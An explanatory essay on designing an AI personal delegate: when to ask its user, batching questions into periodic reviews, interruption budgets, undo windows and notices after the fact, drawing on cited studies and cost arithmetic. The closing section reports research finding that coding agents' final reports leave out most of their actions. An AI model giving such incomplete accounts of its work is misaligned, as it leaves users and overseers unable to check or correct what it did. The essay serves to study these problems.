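Suppose 10 of the 100 questions need an answer within two days, and each missed deadline costs €10. With a review every five days, a question misses its deadline if it comes up more than two days before the next review, which happens three times in five. The six missed deadlines a month would cost €60, more than twice the €24.50 cost of holding the reviews and waiting for them.

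Ana could hold reviews every two days instead, but that would cost €10.50 more a month. Interrupting her for the six questions that can't wait would add only €4.20, if an immediate question costs €1 and an answer during a review costs €0.30. The delegate should therefore save a question only if the next review leaves enough time to carry out the answer before the deadline.

Whether a question can wait depends on how soon the next review is, not only on how often reviews happen. With weekly reviews, a question about a fare that rises in two days can wait if the next review is tomorrow, but not if the last one was yesterday.

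#### Missed reviews

Ana will sometimes skip a review. If she misses half of them at random, the average wait triples from 2.5 to 7.5 days, because a question due at a missed review waits at least until the next one. The review after a missed one is also longer.

Each saved question therefore needs its own default in case the user doesn't answer. If Ana never answers the subscription question, the subscription renews, so she pays another month's fee but keeps the service. For a hotel hold, the default might be to let it expire. If she skips a review, the delegate should check the deadlines again and immediately ask about anything that can't wait until the next one. Otherwise, a question saved on Sunday could expire on Thursday before she sees it.

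### Several agents sharing one person

A delegate may run several tasks at once, each with its own agent, and all of those agents may need answers from the same person. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that at OpenAI, 28.6% of users of the company's coding agent, Codex, had five or more agents running at the same time at some point in the period it covers.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may or may not exist in the records. In each time period, an agent can either search once or do one unit of work that doesn't need the missing information.

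An agent can also submit a question, which stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. Each period a task remains unfinished has a cost, as does each search, submitted question and answer.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. If p is the initial probability that it is there and α is the probability that one search finds it when it is, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

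q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance starts at 30% and drops to 21% after one failure and about 4% after four.

If an agent has asked its question and has no other work, it should keep searching while the person is away as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of an answer, w the cost of a period's delay and c the cost of a search. A successful search saves the person from answering and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should give up after five failed searches.

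#### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

It seems natural for an agent with plenty to do to put off its question. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be right. In one of their examples, the person is available half the time, and a single search has a 50% chance of settling the matter. The search costs 0.1, and every other cost is 1. The expected total cost is then:

| | Search first, and ask if that fails | Ask first, and search if the person is away |
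|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work, it should search for the answer before bothering anyone, since it would otherwise waste that time. If it does have other work, searching would delay that work, but by asking first it can keep working while the person answers.

The difference between 3.60 and 3.55 is tiny, but it changes the agent's behaviour enough to raise the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. A delegate that asks more often may therefore be making better use of the user's time than one that rarely asks.

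Asking first is worthwhile in this example only because the agent can withdraw the question later. Withdrawal reduced the total cost in every setting examined, although in 19% to 40% of them it also increased the number of questions the person answered.

Periodic reviews strengthen the case for asking questions early. The model assigns a penalty to submitting a question because doing so notifies the person. Adding a question to a list that Ana won't open until Sunday hardly disturbs her, so the delegate should record it as soon as it notices the gap and use the days before the review to look for the answer.

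#### Why no question can be ranked alone

An obvious way to order the list is to give each question a score, for example by urgency, and put the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a question's own task always gives the best order. Their example has three tasks:

- Task A is the most urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer.
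- Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search has a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person knows the answer.

The person answers one question per period, and the agents with unanswered questions can search in the meantime.

| Question answered first | Cost with A and B waiting | Cost with A, B and C waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.10 | 7.65 |
| B | 6.14 | 7.36 |
| C | | 7.86 |

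With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first. Adding C reverses the order, even though A and B haven't changed, because answering A first will probably leave both B and C needing answers. If the person answers B first, A will probably be resolved without their help, which leaves them free to answer C.

The order of questions matters less in a review, where Ana can work through the whole list. But if she has time for only five of seventeen questions, the delegate shouldn't ask her urgent ones it can probably settle itself by the evening.

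#### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues also propose a practical policy that calculates the best plan for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay one another by sharing the person. Suppose that searching can't produce the answer for either of two tasks, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total delay cost.

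In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 18% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. On average, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost.

A simpler policy achieved most of this saving without coordinating the agents. It made good decisions for each task but ignored that the tasks shared the same user, and the full policy saved only another 1.1%. In a separate test, the extra saving from coordination grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with a handful of errands would get most of the benefit from a delegate that searches, continues working and withdraws questions at sensible moments, even if it doesn't coordinate the errands.

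The researchers also had AI agents carry out 40 sets of four purchasing tasks, with a scripted person answering their questions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, coordination saved a further 11.2% on average, though this varied widely between the ten sets. It saved nothing when searching was still expensive but the person was always available.

The model leaves out some things that matter to Ana. It assumes that every answer is correct, so its estimated savings don't account for careless replies. Its agents never act on a guess. The person answers one question at a time at unpredictable moments, whereas Ana answers many together. Wang and colleagues expect such sessions to make timing more important, because questions would have to be ready when the session begins. Their results support recording questions early and withdrawing them, but the study didn't test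 scheduled reviews.

### Limiting immediate questions

Some questions can't wait for a review, but a delegate that treats too many as urgent will go back to interrupting its user constantly. An interruption budget limits how many it can ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested budgets of one, two and three questions per task with eight language models on simulated customer-service and shopping tasks. Once an agent had used up its budget, it had to carry on without asking. Exchanges that the task's rules required, such as checking the customer's identity, didn't count toward the budget.

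The researchers measured attention cost as well as the number of questions. A language model scored each question, starting at one unit and adding up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time.

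| Questions allowed per task | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The task reward column makes question budgets look better than they are, because it includes points that agents would have earned without asking anything. Agents with no limit on questions earned an average of 49 points out of 100, but they would have earned about 35 without asking any. A budget of one question keeps 86% of the 49 points, but only about half of the roughly 14 points gained by asking.

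Whether that is a good trade depends on the user and the model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model. At one assumed value for the user's attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, while the other five did best with one. Models that asked more questions did not necessarily gain more. On telecoms tasks without a budget, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.6 and gained 31.9.

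Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, so something outside the model has to enforce the cap, as with a spending limit.

Zhang and colleagues also gave agents a record of the user's earlier answers and had the model check each proposed question against it. This reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Checking questions without that record did more harm than good.

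On shopping tasks, the check also sometimes treated the options listed on a product page as evidence of what the shopper wanted, and blocked questions it should have allowed. Any delegate that withdraws its own questions could make the same mistake, so Ana's should show her which questions it has withdrawn and where it found the answers. She can then notice if it mistook an advertisement for her preference.

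A language model played the user in these tests, and its behaviour affected the results. When GPT-6 Astra could ask only one question, checking against the record raised its reward by 11.7 points if the simulated user revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points if the simulated user followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which of these simulated users is closer to real people.

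The study didn't include reviews, so an agent that had used up its budget had to guess. A personal delegate could save the question instead. Ana might allow one immediate question a day, plus any that concern a loss above €100, and have the rest wait until Sunday. Without the exception for losses, the delegate could ask about a restaurant and then be unable to ask about her deposit that day.

### How people respond to batches

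Nobody appears to have tested periodic reviews with people who use AI delegates. The closest experiments are on phone notifications and email, where people receive news and messages rather than requests to authorise something.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues studied 237 smartphone owners in India for two weeks. An app delivered notifications to one group as usual, to another every hour and to a third at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm. A fourth group received none. Participants could still open any app to check for messages.

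| Compared with usual notifications | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Stress | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Inattention | Lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Feeling productive | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Anxiety | No clear change | No clear change | Higher |
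| Fear of missing notifications | Higher | Slightly higher, but uncertain | Higher |

People who received notifications in three batches a day unlocked their phones 37 times on average, compared with 57 for people with ordinary notifications. Hourly batches did little beyond making people feel less interrupted. This suggests that a delegate that saves its questions for an hour may not help its user much.

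Participants who received three batches a day worried about missing notifications at least as much as those who received none. The researchers compared the groups on many outcomes without adjusting for how many they measured, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also excluded 108 people who started the study but answered too few surveys.

Turning notifications off entirely did no better in *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a later randomised trial of 205 people. Disabling them for a week did not change how often people checked their phones or how long they used them, and it increased their fear of missing out. If Ana doesn't trust her delegate to interrupt her when something is urgent, she may keep opening the queue to check, and then the reviews will save her no time. The delegate should let her look at the queue whenever she wants and tell her exactly what it would interrupt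 her for.

Evidence from workplace email is less encouraging. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* (Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger, 2022) evaluated a one-month programme at a Dutch financial company. The company asked four teams to check email at most three times a day, while three others carried on as usual.

Employees in the first group reported less emotional exhaustion at the end, but the benefit had faded two weeks later. The change over the month was based on data from only 53 people and was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The company also chose the teams by location, so they may have differed from the start.

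Batching seemed to help most when people received at least 25 emails a day and didn't think their organisation expected quick replies. Many participants struggled to keep to the schedule, and 72% named clients as a reason. Ana may have the same difficulty if her delegate saves questions whose answers other people are waiting for. For example, a colleague who asks whether she can meet on Friday needs an answer before her Sunday review.

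### Answering many questions at once

In the invented example, five-day reviews mean that the user answers about 17 questions in one sitting. If the catch rate stays at 60%, the month costs:

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Holding reviews | 6 × €2 | €12.00 |
| Answering questions | 100 × €0.30 | €30.00 |
| Waiting for answers | 100 × 2.5 days × €0.05 | €12.50 |
| Errors the user misses | 2 × €40 | €80.00 |
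| Total | | €134.50 |

Asking questions immediately costs €180 at the same catch rate. The €0.30 is an assumption, based on the idea that most of an interruption's cost comes from switching attention, which the user now does once per review.

The catch rate may well fall when people answer in bulk. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways alerts might wear down doctors: the amount and complexity of the work may overload them, or they may get used to an alert that keeps coming back. A single review could have both effects, particularly if most of the 17 questions look alike.

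Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which is a reason to worry. Results from radiologists, who often read breast scans in long batches, are more hopeful. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which covers 360 experts and more than a million women, the experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 cases read without a break. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* analyzes about three million readings and estimates that the share of cancers readers caught fell only from 88.7% at the tenth case in a batch to 87.7% at the sixtieth.

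These readers are trained specialists who look for one kind of problem in one kind of image, but Ana will answer questions about a subscription, a dentist's appointment and a choice of hotels, probably while doing something else. Although their results show that working in batches needn't ruin attention, Ana is unlikely to be as consistent as they are.

| Catch rate during reviews | Monthly cost with reviews |
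|---|---|
| 60% | €134.50 |
| 45% | €164.50 |
| 30% | €194.50 |
| 13.6% | €227.30 |

Periodic reviews cost less than immediate questions with a 60% catch rate, as long as the reviews' own catch rate stays above about 37%. If it falls below about 27%, it is cheaper to let the delegate act without asking, which costs €200.

Sending fewer separate messages might also help people take in each one. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, each additional message per week lowered health workers' odds of recalling a study message's content by 41% (plausible range 13% to 61%). Periodic reviews would lose any such benefit if the delegate also sent a reminder for every question on the list.

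The delegate can make careless answers less likely by starting with the questions where a wrong answer could lose Ana the most, while she is fresh, and by limiting each review to perhaps ten questions. It shouldn't offer an "approve all" button. It must recheck prices and dates before acting on her answers, because some of the questions will be several days old. If the review includes a summary of completed actions, the open questions should come before it.

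The example overstates the benefit of reviews by assuming that all 100 questions can wait. Of the eight actions in Ana's week, only the subscription clearly could. If 20 questions a month can wait, the formula gives an interval of about 11 days. Reviewing and answering them every ten days would cost €17 a month, including the cost of waiting, compared with €20 for asking immediately. Ana may decide that saving €3 isn't worth it and prefer to answer the occasional question when it comes up.

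## Acting provisionally within an undo window

Ana's delegate can't wait for a periodic review to buy her train ticket, because the fare rises tonight. It should buy the ticket now, since she can return it for a refund until Thursday. This undo window lets the delegate act without interrupting her, but how well it protects her depends on what undoing the purchase actually does and how often she checks what the delegate has done.

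### Three mechanisms called undo

An outbox delays the action. After the delegate finishes an email, the mail program might hold it for an hour before sending it. If Ana cancels within that hour, nobody receives the email and there is nothing to repair.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an earlier state. The delegate acts at once, and a rollback restores that copy. This works for things Ana fully controls, such as files on her own disk.

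Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. The idea comes from database research. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem split a long job into steps and paired each step with another that would counteract it if the job later failed.

| | Outbox | Rollback to a checkpoint | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | The email waits, and cancelling it leaves no trace | The mailbox looks as it did before, but the recipient still has the email | The delegate sends a correction |
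| Deleting a file | The file sits in a trash folder until the window closes | The saved copy comes back | The delegate rebuilds the file or asks a colleague for a copy |
| Buying a train ticket | The order waits, and the fare may rise | The delegate's records no longer show the purchase, but the money is still gone | The delegate cancels the ticket and may lose a fee |

The outbox works best for the email, the saved copy for the file, and compensation for the ticket. The worst surprises are in the rollback column, because a button marked "undo" may restore only the delegate's own records.

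Some undo windows close after a set number of actions rather than a set time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a one-command undo for file changes. The undo list holds the last 50 operations and covers only changes the agent made with its own file tools. A busy agent can push the oldest entry off the list within minutes, although OpenDev also keeps a fuller history in a separate version-control store.

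### GoEx and checking afterwards

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting language-model agents act first. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code or command that will produce it, but accepted that some work, such as an audit report, calls for checking the process too.

Acting first is risky, so GoEx offers two protections, the first of which is undo. When the agent calls an online service, GoEx looks up the call that reverses it in a table. If the table has no entry, GoEx prompts the language model to write one. It then records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but a single mistake can still be serious, for example if it involves a rental deposit. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to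 those calls.

For databases, GoEx can either run a reverse operation later or hold the change open until the user commits it. Holding the change open guarantees that it can be undone but slows the system down. Before relying on a reverse operation that the model wrote, GoEx tries it on a small mock-up of the database.

The second protection, damage confinement, is for actions that nobody can undo. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to their bank account. GoEx limits the possible damage by checking which service the user's request names and giving the agent the password or key for that service only. The check is a plain text search, so it can't distinguish a harmless Slack message from a harmful one.

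GoEx is a design with working software, but Patil and colleagues do not report how often its reversals succeed. Undo is still rare in research on agents that run continuously and remember past work. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Holding some actions and reversing others

Newer systems combine the three mechanisms and choose between them for each action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately because they can be cancelled, but it holds the email. The agent receives a message that the email is queued, then continues. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

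To test this, the researchers had an agent try to send an email during a task that then failed or was called off. They repeated this 100 times for each of five causes of failure or cancellation, and none of the 500 emails should have gone out.

| Method | Emails that went out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classified, so that it wasn't held | 300 |

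Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also blocked every unwanted email, once the researchers had adapted them to the email tool by hand. Holding the emails stopped the unwanted ones, but this depends on someone having classified the tool correctly.

Atomix has less of an advantage when the problem is an unreliable tool. In simulated customer-service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for checkpoint and replay and between zero and two for each of the other methods.

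*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm that appears only when several steps combine. Its example is an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a team chat. Cordon puts outgoing messages in an outbox, makes file changes on a shadow copy and tracks which results each message or change came from. It checks the whole task before releasing anything.

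Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky tasks. Versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around gaps they had identified in those defences, so the comparison favours their system.

Neither system waits for a person by default. Atomix releases the email once earlier work on the same things has finished, and Cordon releases it once its policy checks pass, unless the policy calls for approval. Both would let through a polite, well-formed email that Ana didn't want. A personal delegate also needs to wait until Ana has had a real chance to look at the email.

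### How long the window should be

Suppose Ana checks her delegate's notices at random moments, on average every 8 hours. The probability that she looks at least once during a window of T hours is

1 − e^(−T/8)

Suppose the delegate in the invented example takes all 100 of its monthly actions immediately and sends a notice each time. Reading a notice costs the user €0.20, she spots half the errors in time, and reversing an error costs €4.

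| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reading notices | 100 × €0.20 | €20 |
| Errors she reverses | 2.5 × €4 | €10 |
| Errors she misses | 2.5 × €40 | €100 |
| Total | | €130 |

That equals the cost of holding every action as a draft at a 60% catch rate, and no action has to wait. But to catch half the errors when she recognises 60% of those she looks at, she has to see 83% of the notices in time, which requires a window of a little over 14 hours.

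| Window | Chance that she looks in time | Errors she spots in time | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.1% | 0.1% | €220 |
| 5 minutes | 1% | 0.6% | €219 |
| 1 hour | 12% | 7% | €207 |
| 8 hours | 63% | 38% | €152 |
| 14.3 hours | 83% | 50% | €130 |
| 24 hours | 95% | 57% | €117 |

Never asking costs €200, which is less than the one-hour window costs, because the window adds the cost of reading notices that mostly arrive too late to use. The window becomes cheaper than never asking when she spots more than 11% of the errors in time.

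A 30-second delay is long enough for someone who notices a typo just after pressing "send", but it does almost nothing for a user who is in a meeting when her delegate sends the message.

The formula's result depends heavily on how often Ana checks her phone. In Fitz and colleagues' study, phone owners with ordinary notifications unlocked their phones 57 times a day, or about every 25 minutes. If Ana saw the notice each time she unlocked hers at that rate, a one-hour window would give her a 91% chance of seeing it in time, while a 30-second window would give her only 2%. People also don't check their phones at random times. A one-hour window that opens at midnight is nearly useless because Ana is asleep, so the delegate should pause the window overnight.

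#### The price of waiting

If the action has already taken effect, a longer window costs little. An outbox makes every action wait, including the 95% that are right. Let m be the expected saving if the user looks in time, and d the cost of an hour's delay. It pays to keep holding the action as long as the chance that she first looks in the next moment, times m, exceeds the cost of waiting for that moment. The best window is where the two are equal:

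(m/8) × e^(−T/8) = d, so T = 8 × ln(m/(8d))

In the example, m is 5% × 60% × €40, or €1.20.

| Cost of an hour's delay | Best window | Chance that she looks in time | Saving per action, after delay and €0.20 for the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.01 | 21.7 hours | 93% | €0.70 |
| €0.05 | 8.8 hours | 67% | €0.16 |
| €0.10 | 3.2 hours | 33% | −€0.12 |

If delaying a message costs more than about €0.07 an hour, holding it in the outbox costs more than it saves. Delaying an ordinary reply to a colleague may well cost more than that, since the colleague is waiting too. A "send now" button would shorten the delay when Ana checks the outbox early.

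#### When a fifth of the actions are final

The €130 total holds only if the user can reverse every action. If 20% of the actions are irreversible, then on average one of the five errors can't be undone, which costs €40. Of the other four, she catches and reverses two, which costs €8, and misses two, which costs €80. With €20 for the notices, the total rises to €148. Each additional 10 percentage points of irreversible actions adds €9.

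The true share is uncertain. In the registry that Waghmare and Sufi compiled, 115 of 536 tools (21%) have a draft label of "irreversible", but most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are labeled irreversible, and at that rate the month would cost €181. The labels don't show how often anyone uses each tool, but they are a reason to be wary of low estimates for a delegate whose work is mostly sending and buying.

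### Withdrawal rights as a ready-made window

The law already provides an undo window for many online purchases. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most distance contracts without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, while the buyer usually pays to send the goods back. Since June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal function there.

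Two features of this window are worth copying. It is long enough that Ana could miss one weekly review and still catch a wrong purchase at the next, and it opens when she can see what she bought. If a delegate orders a coat in the wrong size on Monday, nobody may notice until the parcel arrives on Friday, so a 24-hour window starting at the order would close too early.

The exceptions cover much of what a personal delegate buys. There is no right of withdrawal for hotel rooms, hire cars, restaurant bookings or event tickets for a set date, and the directive excludes most passenger transport from these rules. Ana's train ticket is refundable only because the rail company sells it on those terms. The exceptions also include custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and goods sealed for hygiene reasons once the buyer has opened them. A buyer can lose the right to withdraw from a download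 by agreeing that it should start immediately.

The United States has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase, so a buyer there depends mainly on the shop's policy. A delegate should therefore look up the terms of each purchase and state the deadline in its notice to the user, for example "refundable until Thursday, 18:00".

### When the undo fails

#### The effect has already spread

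A correction can make things worse, since a note asking a colleague to ignore the last email may make her read it more closely. A booking can also affect other people before it is cancelled. Atomix makes reservations immediately, so the hotel sees them before anyone has decided whether to keep them. A small restaurant may turn away another party while it holds the table.

#### The compensation doesn't work

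A refund request can fail, or the delegate may choose the wrong remedy. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on the language model to find the operation that reverses each tool's action, because the model can invent one. Whoever sets up a delegate can avoid this by writing down the cancellation step for each kind of purchase and testing it once on a cheap item.

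The delegate also needs authority to undo what it has done. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensating action as a new action that requires its own permission. If Ana's mandate let her delegate buy tickets but not cancel them, she would have to cancel them herself.

Some failures leave a task half done. If the delegate emails two colleagues a new meeting time and the second email bounces, the first colleague already has the new time. Atomix retries, then stops and records what went out and what didn't. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that software layered on top of the individual services can't do better, because the services themselves would have to coordinate their actions.

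#### The rollback repeats a payment

A rollback can make the delegate forget that it has paid. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent paid again in all ten trials when it was restored to a point before the payment, but never when it wasn't restored.

Something similar happens when a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small open models on 12 business tasks. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

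The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a reference number that stays the same on every attempt so that the service can ignore repeats. It raised the recovery rate from 65% to 100% for wire transfers and from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals, with no duplicates. It did not help with services that ignore it, and half of the 12 tasks had no protection against duplicates. Across all tasks, the share of trials with duplicates fell only to 45%.

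Ana's delegate should therefore keep its record of payments where a rollback doesn't change it, and check with the bank or shop before paying a second time. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' Cordon resends a message after a crash only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

#### Later work depends on the step

If the delegate books a hotel on Monday and a restaurant near it on Tuesday, cancelling the hotel on Wednesday leaves a dinner reservation in the wrong part of town. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring an old copy erased everyone's later work, but two other procedures preserved all of it. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since. The other removed the agent's edit and kept later changes to other paragraphs, but left the file alone if someone had changed the same line. Both sometimes left the mistake for a person to fix.

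For a whole task, Zhai and colleagues propose going back only as far as the first action that conflicts with what the user now wants. They compared this with starting over in simulated tasks such as planning an event. A language model rated the results about equally, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. Starting over discarded 11.4 completed steps on average, compared with 0.8 for the partial rollback.

The partial rollback did use about 17% more text processing. The test also covered only simple cases, in which each change of mind contradicted one particular earlier action. The practical benefit for Ana is that the delegate can show her what else a reversal affects: "Cancelling the hotel also means moving Tuesday's dinner."

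Rolling back doesn't help if the delegate then repeats the mistake. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed agent runs. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An undo button should therefore come with a text field where Ana can say what was wrong.

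#### The user never looks

If Ana stops looking in, the delegate can limit the damage by noticing her absence and holding its work as drafts instead of acting provisionally. She looks in every 8 hours on average, so a two-day gap would occur by chance after only about one look-in in 400. Such a gap probably means she is ill, travelling or no longer reading the notices. If the delegate switches to drafts at that point, about seven actions will have gone unsupervised, with an expected loss of €13.

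### Whether silence is consent

Every undo window lets an action go ahead, or stand, if the user doesn't object. People disagree about whether not objecting counts as consent.

Supporters can point out that Ana agreed to the arrangement when she set it up, so her silence on Tuesday only leaves that agreement in place. Similarly, in common-law countries, a person who learns that a human agent has exceeded their authority and keeps the benefit without objecting may be bound by what the agent did.

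An explicit yes may be no better than silence as evidence that an action is right. In the example, 5% of actions are wrong. If the user reviews each one and catches 60% of the errors, 2.1% of the actions she approves are still wrong. If she instead stays silent through a 24-hour undo window, 2.2% of the actions left in place are wrong. On these figures, a careful user's silence is better evidence than a yes from someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of errors. At that rate, 4.3% of approved actions would be wrong.

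The same arithmetic also supports an objection to undo windows. After 30 seconds of silence, 5.0% of the actions are wrong, the same share as before, because hardly anyone has looked. Whoever sets the length of the window can therefore get "consent" from people who never knew there was anything to decide. The burden falls on the people least able to check in time, such as someone in hospital, and a company that earns money on each purchase has a reason to keep the window short.

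Courts and lawmakers are wary of treating silence as agreement for this reason. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, an English case from 1862, an uncle wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his own if he heard no more about it. The nephew didn't reply, and the court held that he hadn't sold it. Likewise, under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who doesn't respond to goods they never ordered hasn't agreed to pay for them. Even the rule about human agents applies only if the person knew the important facts.

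A user's silence during the undo window is weak evidence of agreement if they have read the notice, and no evidence if they haven't opened it. The delegate can usually tell these cases apart by recording whether the user opened the notice, though a user may open it without reading it.

Ana's earlier agreement can justify leaving an action in place while she is away, provided she set the limits herself and could bear the loss. That covers the €60 train ticket but not the email to her employer, which should stay in the outbox until she releases it, however long that takes. When the delegate estimates what she wants next time, it should not use notices she never opened as evidence.

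## Telling the user after the fact

The delegate buys Ana's visiting sister an €18 museum ticket for Saturday at 10:00, not knowing that she sleeps late. The museum gives no refunds, but once the delegate tells Ana about the purchase, she can still exchange the ticket for a later slot or give it to a friend. If the museum has charged her card twice, she can use the delegate's record to claim the second payment back. She can also prevent similar mistakes by telling the delegate that her sister sleeps late before it books Sunday's tour, or by no longer letting it book outings.

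### What the notice should contain

| Item | In the notice about the ticket | What Ana can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What the delegate did | Bought one adult ticket for Saturday at 10:00, €18, no refund | Spot a wrong date or price |
| Its authority | Your mandate of 3 March: outings up to €20 | Find the rule to change |
| What it assumed | Saturday morning suits your sister, because your calendar is empty | Correct a wrong guess |
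| Evidence | Links to the museum's confirmation and the card payment | Check the details, or support a claim |
| What she can still repair | One free change of time slot on the museum's website, until Friday at 18:00 | Act before the chance expires |

The assumption is easy to leave out because it isn't an action and no log records it automatically. But without it, a notice about a wrong guess looks the same as a notice about a right one. Ana would see a valid ticket at a fair price and wouldn't know that the delegate had guessed her sister's habits from an empty calendar.

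### Alerts, summaries and logs

| Form | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instant alert | Arrives while repairs are still cheap | Frequent alerts teach the user to ignore them |
| Daily or weekly summary | One sitting covers many actions, and repeated mistakes stand out | Some repair deadlines pass before it arrives |
| Log opened on demand | Keeps the detail needed for a dispute | Protects nobody until someone opens it |

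In the invented example, the delegate takes all 100 of its monthly actions without asking and sends four weekly summaries. Reading each summary costs the user €2. She spots half the errors, and repairing one costs €20.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reading summaries | 4 × €2 | €8 |
| Errors she repairs | 2.5 × €20 | €50 |
| Errors she misses | 2.5 × €40 | €100 |
| Total | | €158 |

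Never asking costs €200, and the summaries cost less if she spots more than 8% of the errors. An undo window costs €130 if she spots the same share of errors, because reversing an action is cheaper than repairing its effects.

The €158 leaves out any benefit from learning, which could be larger than the benefit from repairs. She spots and repairs 2.5 errors a month, saving €20 each, or €50 in total. Preventing an error saves €30 on average, because she would have repaired half of such errors at a cost of €20 each and missed the other half, which cost €40 each. If each error she spots leads to a correction that prevents one similar error, she saves €75.

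Reading alerts for all 100 actions would cost €20 at €0.20 each, €12 more than reading the summaries. If she spots the same number of errors either way, alerts are worthwhile only if hearing about errors sooner saves at least €4.80 per repair.

For some actions, a weekly summary can come too late for the user to fix a mistake. If Ana has two days to change a time slot, the summary reaches her in time in only two cases out of seven. The delegate should send an alert if the chance to repair an action ends before the next summary, or if the delegate is likely to repeat the action before then. It can report other actions in the summary. Spending still needs a limit.

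### What agents leave out or get wrong

A report to the user is only useful if it is accurate, and in most current systems the agent reports on its own work. Much of the evidence on these reports comes from a public collection of real coding sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Developers contribute sessions by installing a tool that records what they ask and what the agent does.

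In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,115 of these sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims about them. On average, reports covered about one action in eleven. A language model reconstructing the kinds of action from the report alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

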